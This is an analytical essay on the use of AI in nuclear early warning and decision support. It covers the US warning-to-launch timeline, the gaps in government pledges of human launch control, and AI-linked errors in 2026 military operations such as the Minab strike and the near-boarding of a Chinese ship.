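# AI in Nuclear Early Warning and Decision Support: What Pledges of Human Launch Control Leave Open

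## How a nuclear warning becomes a launch decision

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. Computers have been part of it since the Cold War. As armed forces consider giving more of this work to artificial intelligence, several nuclear-armed governments have pledged that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

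Critics of these launch-control pledges worry about what happens before a leader decides whether to launch. The leader is at the end of a chain in which other people and a good deal of software have already assessed whether an attack is under way, how big it is and which responses are available. The work that precedes and informs the leader's decision is called *upstream*. If AI does this work, the critics argue, the leader may only be approving what a machine has in effect decided. How serious this concern is depends on how the chain works and how much time it leaves people to reconsider. The American chain is the best documented, although much of it remains secret.

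### From launch to alarm

US infrared satellites detect the heat from a large ballistic missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to three headquarters: NORAD in Colorado, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which would send out a launch order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of US launch authority, lists five large ground radars with a range of about 3,000 miles, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. These would detect an intercontinental missile later than the satellites, roughly ten minutes after launch.

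American officers do not treat a warning as a real threat until two physically different kinds of sensor agree, a rule officially called dual phenomenology. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) quote the Pentagon's wording, which requires confirmation from "two independent information sources using different physical principles". The rule reduces false alarms. Solar glare can look like a launch to an infrared satellite, but it does not return the radar echo of a warhead. If each kind of sensor showed a false attack in one hour out of every thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would do so in the same hour about one hour in a million.

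The multiplication assumes unrelated faults, so it fails when a single fault can corrupt everything the officers see. This happened in 1979, when human error put a simulated Soviet attack into the live US warning system, and again in 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Officers recognised both as false before any president faced a decision. Still, any software between the sensors and the people reading them could cause this kind of shared fault.

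Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction whose details may since have changed. The instruction divides warning into three jobs: detection (picking out a launch from background noise), discrimination (using information such as heading and location to judge whether the launch threatens US interests), and notification (telling the command centres). Lowering the threshold for reporting reduces the number of missed attacks but produces more false reports, and according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders have deliberately set the threshold low because their forces have so little time to react. Warning of an attack on North America is supposed to be close to error-free, even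 though some of the same satellites serve both purposes.

Officers at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. They do not go on sensor data alone. As Chambers and colleagues point out, analysts also weigh the international situation, so the same blip means one thing in a quiet week and another in the middle of a crisis. (The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who reported a satellite alarm as false in 1983, was making a judgment of this sort.)

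### The conference and the order

If confidence is high enough, the officers start calling their superiors. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that duty officers bring in advisers, then more senior people, and the president only if the warning has still not been dismissed. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president immediately. Many of these conferences end without the president joining, some because the participants conclude that the warning was false.

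The first call is an emergency conference to discuss what is happening and how to respond. If the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, it becomes a nuclear decision conference, which has its own procedure for choosing an option and confirming the order. Participation depends partly on luck. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reported that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, the alert often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command.

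That officer briefs the president on the options. Most come from the "black book", a set of strike plans that military planners and lawyers prepare in advance. An aide carries it near the president in a satchel called the "football". Planners cut the book down after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense to use in a hurry, and a military aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also ask for a new plan. Planners could put together a small strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons for new objectives. Or the president can wait to see whether anything lands.

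The US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. He confirms his identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit", and the command centre turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send in about a minute. Crews of land-based missiles can fire as little as two minutes after receiving the message, while submarine crews need about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile once it has been launched.

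### Counting the minutes

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Blair (2007) gave a range of 12 to 30 minutes. A president who wants to use the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them has less time than this, since the missiles need to get clear. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, cites a 1975 RAND report that put the gap between the president's decision and missiles at high altitude at about seven minutes. Subtraction gives the rest:

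| | Land-based missile | Submarine missile, fired from nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Satellites detect the launch | almost at once | almost at once |
| Radar confirms it | about minute 10 | depends on the launch point |
| Last moment to decide, for the silo missiles to escape | about minute 23 | about minute 8 |
| Time between radar confirmation and that moment | about 13 minutes | less than 8 minutes |

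Those 13 minutes must cover the final assessment, locating the president, the briefing, the deliberation and reading the code. Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing might last only 30 seconds and the president might have six minutes or less to decide. That leaves about six and a half minutes for everything else. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten minutes for the president, and a president who got the full ten would have to be on the line by about minute 13. Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes" because confirming that the attack is real takes up so much of the half-hour. Lewis also gives an upper limit for everyone involved, including warning crews, of 28 minutes for silo missiles or 18 for submarines, which subtracts only the two or twelve minutes that the launch process takes.

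So how much time the president has depends heavily on how long it takes others to detect and assess the warning. Calling him before radar has confirmed an attack could give him several more minutes, but it risks waking him for a false alarm. Blair thought this was already happening. He wrote that officers had not notified a president during even the worst false alarms of the Cold War, but had done so several times over ambiguous launches in the decade or so before 2018. Software that could confirm or rule out an attack sooner would also give the president more time, which is a large part of AI's appeal.

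Chambers and colleagues think only a huge strike on the silos would give a president a half-hour deadline, and they consider such a strike extremely unlikely. Submarines at sea would survive it, and official policy is not to rely on launching before impact. They expect a decision about nuclear use to arise more plausibly from a regional war, over hours or days, with advisers alternating between reading the situation and drafting responses. Blair would reply that practice has never matched the policy. He quotes General Lee Butler, once head of the strategic forces, who said that commanders never accepted the idea of absorbing a first blow and built procedures that pushed presidents "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Both views can be right, because a president is not physically compelled to fire within the half-hour, but the checklists and compressed briefing exist for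 the case in which he does. A tired person on a bad phone line may not find it easy to depart from them.

Outsiders know much less about other countries. Blair described Russia's warning and command system as geared, like the American one, to launching before enemy missiles arrive. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes China's system as simpler, with less old hardware to replace. China may be moving closer to the American and Russian approach. The Jamestown Foundation, citing a December 2025 Pentagon report, describes a developing Chinese ability to detect incoming missiles and fire back before they detonate. India and Pakistan place authority in councils under their prime ministers, with command centres close to the political leadership.

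### Tactical and strategic warning

Everything so far concerns *tactical warning*, notice that someone has launched an attack. *Strategic warning* is a judgment, made before any launch, that an adversary is preparing one. It rests on intelligence, such as intercepted orders or signs that mobile launchers are leaving their garrisons. Sources use these terms differently. The Strategic Command instruction defines strategic warning so broadly that it can come minutes or days before hostilities. Saltini and colleagues also use the term for detecting launches, while Chambers and colleagues prefer "pre-tactical warning" for the earlier kind.

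The distinction matters because the two-sensor rule protects only tactical warning. A missile in flight gives off heat and reflects radar, so two instruments can check it independently. Those instruments cannot detect an adversary's intentions. Analysts can compare several intelligence sources, but all of them may reflect the same misreading of those intentions.

Chambers and colleagues want more investment in strategic warning because it would let advisers start work before a missile alarm limits their time. They think a false positive would do limited harm, since the warning is meant to prompt planning, not a launch. They seem to underestimate the risk. By their own account, analysts use the international situation to help decide whether a missile alarm is genuine. If a mistaken strategic warning has already persuaded analysts that an attack is coming, this check on a false tactical warning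 is weaker.

### Old automation and new

Much of the automation in this chain is *rule-based*, meaning that a programmer specifies in advance what the software should do. Saltini and colleagues describe warning software that raises an alert when a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold, and programs that track force readiness and compose the launch message after a human has decided to launch. In principle, someone can find out why an alarm went off by looking up the rule. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, notes that such software handles predictable inputs well but does poorly in situations its rules do not cover.

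In *machine learning*, engineers supply examples instead of writing the rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, is trained this way, largely on text, and can summarize intelligence reports or list possible responses. Saltini objects that these newer systems can give wrong answers that sound certain, and that people have great difficulty tracing how they got from input to output. These problems are especially serious when only eight minutes remain to make a decision.

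Upstream of the leader, AI can enter at three points:

- Fusion, meaning the combination of data from several sensors into one picture. AI might do this faster and separate warheads from decoys better. It could also become the shared fault that defeats the two-sensor rule, if one program processes both streams and officers see only its merged result.
- Assessment, meaning the judgment of whether the picture shows an attack and how confident to be. Predictions of an adversary's intentions belong here too.
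- Options, meaning the drafting, ranking and display of responses. The US Air Force was already leading work on a display tool for the president in 2019, though as a visual aid and not as a source of recommendations.

None of these involves a machine launching a weapon, so a government could use AI for all three and still meet the exact terms of a promise that a human makes the final decision.

### What a human in the loop can and cannot do

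Discussions of human control usually use three phrases. With a *human in the loop*, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself, but a person supervises and can step in. With a *human out of the loop*, it acts by itself and no one can intervene.

A single warning system can have humans in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop at different steps. In the procedures that Hayes describes, an operator handling regional missile warnings in peacetime is in the loop, because the operator must take two separate actions before a report goes out. In a crisis, the site commander can reduce the two actions to one. Analysts who can cancel an alert that software has already sent are on the loop. When the same message arrives by both a fast channel and a slow backup, a program deletes the duplicate with no human involved. Whether a human is in the loop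 can therefore be answered only for particular steps, not for a whole command system.

A person can formally approve decisions yet almost never change the outcome the machine points to. Such a person has a *nominal human role*. Saltini fears that AI's speed could reduce operators to "mere observers". A low rate of overruling does not prove on its own that a role is nominal, because nobody should often overrule a machine that is nearly always right. The test is whether the person catches the machine's errors.

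People can rely on an automated system too much or too little. *Automation bias* is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output (an officer reports a phantom attack up the chain of command because it is on the screen), and errors of omission, where someone misses something because the machine did not flag it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, expects the bias to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Whether this is safer than automation bias depends on the advice. An officer who rejects a correct verdict of "false alarm" pushes the president towards the same mistake as one who accepts an incorrect verdict of "attack".

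## What the launch-control pledges cover and leave open

Governments have made two kinds of pledges of human control over nuclear weapons. The narrower kind covers only the leader's decision to use the weapons, while the broader kind also covers the work that informs that decision. A narrower pledge therefore puts no limit on the use of AI in that work. The two kinds differ by a few words, which news reports sometimes leave out.

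### "Informing and executing"

The United States, Britain and France have made the broader pledge. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A few months earlier, the three governments had jointly promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for the same sort of actions, without mentioning a loop. They did so in a paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire such weapons.

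Neither promise mentions AI, so both apply equally to the older rule-based software that armed forces already had. Under the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes examined, software sends some alerts automatically, and analysts can cancel them afterwards. If such an alert contributed to a president's decision, no human was involved when it was sent. An official could argue that this was consistent with the promises because sending the alert was not a "critical" action, or because the officers who assessed it later supplied the human control. A government that let a machine-learning system judge whether an attack was real could make the same two arguments.

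The American promise has survived a change of president, at least in its joint form. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on 31 October for all three governments, repeats the commitment to human control over actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions". It does not use the phrase "in the loop". That stricter standard rests on the 2022 review alone, and a later administration is free to replace it.

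The same formula reached a wider group in September 2024, at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul. According to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024), 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action", and China did not sign. The United States signed it. GZERO quotes the nuclear clause as a promise of human control "for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". GZERO's ellipsis omits the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", the only part that shows how far back in the decision process the promise applies.

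Support for the summits has since weakened among the biggest powers. Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. That decision does not cancel the American endorsement of the earlier Seoul text.

### "The decision to use"

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the narrower pledge at their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's agreement was an achievement, since GZERO had reported only two months earlier that China had refused a similar commitment.

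Suppose a program merges China's satellite and radar data, estimates a 95 per cent chance that an attack is under way and ranks one retaliatory strike first. Xi relies on this output and orders the strike. China has kept its promise because a human decided to use nuclear weapons, even if the estimate was baseless. Under the Western formula, a person would also have to control the merging, the estimate and the ranking, if these steps count as "critical". The Lima statement also leaves out decisions short of using the weapons, such as putting missiles on higher alert, which could frighten an adversary into acting first.

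The statement is a political affirmation by two leaders, one of whom left office two months later. Other governments still treated it as current after a year. In a UN debate in October 2025, Australia counted it among the "existing commitments" of China and the United States.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, among them the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. This is the only statute among these texts, but the human action it protects comes after the president has decided, and it does not require a human to assess the warning. The provision is a statement of policy rather than a prohibition, and Congress can amend or drop the language in any of its annual defence authorisation acts.

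### The General Assembly's resolution

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, goes further than any of these pledges, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. These systems include the warning sensors and the software that interprets their data, so the demand covers the entire chain from warning to launch.

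The second paragraph is weaker. In it, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming human control and oversight and stating that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A program that raised a false alarm but left the president to initiate the decision would be consistent with that statement. In UN usage, "nuclear-weapon States" tends to mean the five that the NPT recognises, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the paragraph does not apply to them.

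In the preamble, the Assembly does recognise the upstream problem. It worries that AI could cause "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and leave less time to respond. It also oddly describes automation bias as "impacting training data and algorithmic design". Automation bias is a fault in how people treat a machine's output, so a state could fix its data and algorithms without reducing it.

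Mexico told other governments that the resolution it had drafted created no new mechanism or process, but none of the nuclear-armed states voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed the resolution, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

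The three Western governments voted against the resolution, complaining that it did not say enough about AI's potential benefits. They restated their own pledge of human control in the next sentence. Their position is less contradictory than it looks, because the pledge lets them decide which actions are critical, whereas the Assembly wanted human control over the whole system and asked them to publish how they would put it into practice.

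Russia's delegate called the resolution premature and said that such discussions belonged primarily among states with nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the disarmament committee's debate. The delegate also said that governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, which would leave any pledge open to "varied interpretations". Russia is right about the definitions, whatever its motives. It offered no pledge of its own in that speech.

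Supporters of the resolution had trouble with the same point. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text failed to address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Australia, also in favour, welcomed the draft as a signal about "human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is the Lima formula and much less than the first paragraph demands.

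Pakistan abstained for different reasons. As Mennesson and Harjani report, it thought the resolution neglected nuclear risks from AI outside command systems and overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in running those systems and in what they disclose. India's spoken explanation of its votes dealt with other drafts. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces runs counter to all the pledges. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. It is unclear whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so on standing orders.

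The resolution is not legally binding. It put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session but did not commit anyone to a new text. Governments also discussed military AI more generally in Geneva in June 2026. Klare calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices (*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story (*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 95.5 WSB, 2026).

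| Text | Steps it reaches | Does it bind? | Words left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Warning, assessment and options where "critical"; execution | No, one administration's policy | "critical", "in the loop" |
| US, British and French promise, 2022, repeated in 2025 | The same | No, a political commitment | "critical", "control", "involvement" |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | The same | No | "critical", "control", "involvement" |
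| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use | No, a political commitment | "control" |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | A law, but only a statement of policy | "positive human actions", "compromise" |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | The whole command system | No | "control", "oversight", "autonomously initiate" |

### The criticism as an argument

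Several writers have given reasons not to rely on these pledges. Mennesson and Harjani warn that AI's speed could leave too little time for deliberation and diplomacy. They add that operators under pressure may rely too much on a model's recommendations because these can seem more objective than a human assessment. Saltini and Shanahan have raised similar concerns. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that experts, including some former military officials, also warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems behind a launch decision.

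Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A leader who faces a possible attack knows little beyond what the warning system and advisers provide, and has little time to find out more. (Empirical)
2. States are giving AI a substantial part in merging sensor data, judging whether an attack is under way or drafting responses, or they soon will. (Empirical)
3. These AI systems will sometimes be wrong in ways that their users cannot easily see. (Empirical)
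4. Under pressure, officers and leaders will usually accept what the system tells them, even when it is wrong. (Empirical)
5. People who approve a machine's output but would not catch its errors do not control the outcome. (Conceptual)
6. A state keeps its pledge as long as a human gives the final approval. (A reading of the texts)
7. Therefore a state can keep its pledge while a machine in effect settles whether it launches. (Conclusion)

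Premise 1's claim that there is little time is well supported for a surprise attack on the United States, but less so for a slower regional war, in which advisers could question an assessment. The argument depends most on premise 4. If officers tend to distrust the machine rather than trust it, its assessment does not settle the decision.

Critics of the launch-control pledges need to show that AI would displace the judgment of the officers below the president. Showing that the president has little time to decide is not enough, because presidents have always depended on other people's assessments. A president who accepts a general's word in three minutes is not checking the general's work, but human judgment still governs the outcome because the general and the duty officers exercised it. If AI supplies the assessments, there might be no point in the chain at which a person really judged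 whether the attack was happening.

The officers' control is also a matter of degree, which premise 5 doesn't adequately account for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces a convincing false report of an attack once every 20 years. If the officers catch nine in ten of these reports, one gets past them every 200 years on average. If they catch half, one does so every 40 years. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the second lets through five times as many false reports. None of the pledges sets a standard for how many errors the humans should catch.

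### Two replies

Defenders of the pledges can say that governments meant them only as a first step. Mennesson and Harjani call resolution 80/23 a "first stepping stone" and argue that starting a continuing discussion was more realistic than trying to impose direct constraints on nuclear-armed states. This defense has some merit. Even the Lima statement rules out handing the launch decision itself to a machine, and rivals can agree on such a rule fairly easily because it does not touch the warning systems they most want to keep secret.

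But those who call the pledges a first step concede that the gap exists, and little since Lima suggests that a second step will come soon. The United States and China did not join the declaration in A Coruña. No nuclear-armed state supported the General Assembly's resolution. The United States voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying that it risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". Russia wants the nuclear-armed states to talk among themselves first. That might be more productive, since those states run the systems, but it would exclude most of the governments asking for more.

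A better reply to premise 6 is that the word "informing" already covers the gap, at least in the pledge's wording. If the United States, Britain and France must keep human control over the actions that inform a decision, their pledge covers more than the launch itself, and a human signature at the very end is not enough to satisfy it.

But the reply works for only three of the nine nuclear-armed states, and Russia and China are not among them. In the resolution's preamble, the General Assembly credits only China, the United States, France and Britain with any pledge. It mentions only the Lima version of the American pledge, although the United States had joined the broader one. Several proposals would extend the broader commitment to more states or make it more precise.

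Even for the three Western states, what the pledges require depends on what "control" means. On a strict reading, an officer who approves whatever the screen shows is not in control, so a government that relied on such an officer would be breaking its pledge. A looser reading would count that officer's approval as control. The governments have not said which reading they accept. The strict one is more natural, because "control" would otherwise add nothing to "involvement", but a government that accepted it would have to find out how often its officers catch the machine's mistakes.

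## AI now used in missile warning and military intelligence

The argument against the pledges holds only if states are giving AI a substantial role in warning and assessment, or soon will. The United States already does so in conventional war, where it used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran in 2026. For nuclear warning, the public record consists mostly of plans, so the known failures come from conventional operations. These failures are still relevant because some of the same sensors and intelligence reports would inform a nuclear decision.

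### What the Pentagon uses and what it has asked for

Maven is the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. By 2019 US forces in Iraq and Syria were using it to pick out people and vehicles in images and video, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The current version, the Maven Smart System, runs on Palantir software, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The total reached 13,000 after a month.

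Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear use they name is cybersecurity for command systems, where AI would protect the network without judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. This is an outside assessment of a secret subject, but it counts against the idea that machines already do the officers' work in nuclear warning. It is less reassuring about a regional war, in which ordinary intelligence analysis would shape a leader's view of the enemy long before anyone fired a missile.

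In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose software called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. The request covers space and missile threats generally. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, mentions no specific role in nuclear warning and relates the project to missile defence, where crews short of interceptors must quickly decide which threats to shoot at. The software would merge live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, then issue alerts, each with a confidence score. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

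The alerts are supposed to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", and the software would also pass its results directly to other machines. Whoever configures the product would choose among these three degrees of human control, and that choice could change in a crisis. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes examined already lets a site commander cut the operator's two confirming actions to one.

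The new software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, which a single compressed video stream can use, with occasional bursts of up to five gigabytes. That rate is low for so many inputs, so other programs would presumably have to filter the raw data first. The new software could not recover anything they wrongly discarded.

Software that merges intelligence reports with sensor data into one confidence score may also lead analysts to count the intelligence twice, because they already weigh the international situation when they judge an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before anyone looks at the evidence. A sensor reading that is 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise raises the odds to 1 to 10. Intelligence that is ten times more likely if an attack is coming makes the odds even, or 50 per cent. If an officer then adjusts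 that score for the same intelligence, the odds become 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. Designers could reduce this risk by displaying a separate score based on the sensors alone.

General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, set out its public position at a conference in October 2024, saying that AI would improve decision-making but that the military must never let it make the decisions. He was discussing the modernisation of nuclear command and control, so the command clearly wants AI somewhere in that system. His assurance covers the decision itself, which was not the main worry of the pledges' critics.

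| Status | Examples | Possible part in nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Maven Smart System; chatbots that intelligence analysts consult | No public sign of a part in detecting missiles; could inform a judgment that an adversary is preparing to attack |
| In development | AI for the cybersecurity of command systems, some of which may already be in use; AI for air and missile defence, on which Northrop Grumman and the firm Camgian announced a partnership in July 2026 | Protecting the network; helping to intercept missiles |
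| Only proposed | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | None stated, though it would merge the kinds of data that warning officers use |

Some tools in other projects go further and predict an adversary's intentions or draft courses of action for a commander.

### What AI could improve

The most straightforward benefit of AI would be fewer false tracks. Tracking software joins detections from successive scans into a path, called a track. Random noise or reflected sunlight sometimes lines up well enough to produce a track when there is no missile. Older software rejects false tracks by fixed rules, such as discarding any object that turns more sharply than a missile could. With machine learning, engineers label past tracks as real or false and train a program to tell them apart using brightness, speed, shape of path and other features together. This can catch false tracks that pass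 every individual rule. It is much less clear how far the US military relies on such filters to warn of an attack on North America.

Any filter of this kind will sometimes delete the track of a real missile. If it deleted one real track in 100 at random, officers facing 200 missiles would still see about 198 of them, and their response would hardly change. A single-missile attack would have a one-in-100 chance of going unseen. But the errors might not be random. If all 200 missiles were of a new type, the filter could reject every one, and officers would see none of them. Engineers also have no recordings of a nuclear attack to train the filter on, only data from test flights, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. Marking doubtful tracks and leaving them on the screen would be safer, although officers would then have more to look at.

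AI could also spot a failing sensor. A program trained on normal readings can flag a satellite whose output drifts from that pattern or differs from that of neighbouring satellites. Such a program might have caught the faulty computer chip that produced a false warning in 1980. Simpler error-checking might have caught it too, so the case supports better checks in general as much as it supports AI.

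Supporters also expect AI to give leaders more time to think. Any real savings would have to come from the human steps: the assessment, the phone calls and the briefing. No program can speed up radar confirmation, because the missile must first rise into view, and a five-second processing delay would use less than 1 per cent of the roughly 13 minutes left after confirmation. If software shortened the assessment by two minutes, a president who would otherwise have had six minutes would have eight, which is a substantial gain. The other way to save time is to act on the satellites alone, which would mean abandoning the two-sensor rule.

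Leaders may not get the time that the software saves. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Commanders could have used the time saved to examine each target for longer. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military deploys such systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators get an "exceedingly small" window to review them. Nuclear commanders have no comparable reason to want more targets per hour, but they do have missiles to protect, and planners may start to expect faster decisions once they know that faster assessments are possible.

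### China, Russia and other nuclear-armed states

Outsiders know very little about what the other nuclear-armed states have done. In 2019 Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China to create a missile warning system, but that is not evidence that the system uses AI. Chinese engineers have published research on using machine learning to recognise missiles and warheads, but those papers are poor evidence that the country's military uses the method.

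Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. It relied on preset conditions, such as signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with commanders. Accounts differ on how much its crew would have had to do. Perimeter shows that a nuclear-armed state once accepted extensive automation near the launch decision. It is not a machine-learning system, and its present condition is secret.

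Britain relies on American satellites for early warning, so a change in American software could affect a British prime minister's decision as well as the president's. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea disclose almost nothing about AI in their nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 agreement with the United States a "valuable first step", but it did not require either country to disclose what its warning systems contain.

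### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident in September, citing four unnamed people. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the intelligence report "immediately set off alarm bells".

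The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot drew a false conclusion from a mix of open-source information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions). The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for an intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

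The commanders treated the report as accurate and began planning an interception, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. In the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four sources described an armed boarding party and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding. CNN's sources did not explain what made the officials look again. It may have been a routine check before a risky operation or one sceptical person, and these explanations have quite different implications for how safe the process is.

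The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias, but the commanders' mistake was apparently to trust what they took for an ordinary analyst's work. Officials found out about the AI only when they examined the report. A rule that reports must disclose any use of AI and list the underlying evidence separately might have helped, whereas a warning to be sceptical of machines would not have helped people who did not know that a machine was involved. According to Schuler, the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

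This case supports both sides of the argument about human control. The analyst and the commanders accepted a false claim that could have led to a clash with China. Other people then rejected it, in wartime and with aircraft already on their way. But the officials had time to check the claim, because the ship would still be there if checking took a while. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second phrase is the source's opinion, and is true only if the boarding would have gone ahead and China would have responded with force.

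*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, while a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

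The underlying error was a human one, made years earlier. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American analyst recorded in a digital tool that the site had changed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its label. A replacement for the database is years behind schedule.

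People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the AI-based Maven Smart System later recommended the site, still labelled as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

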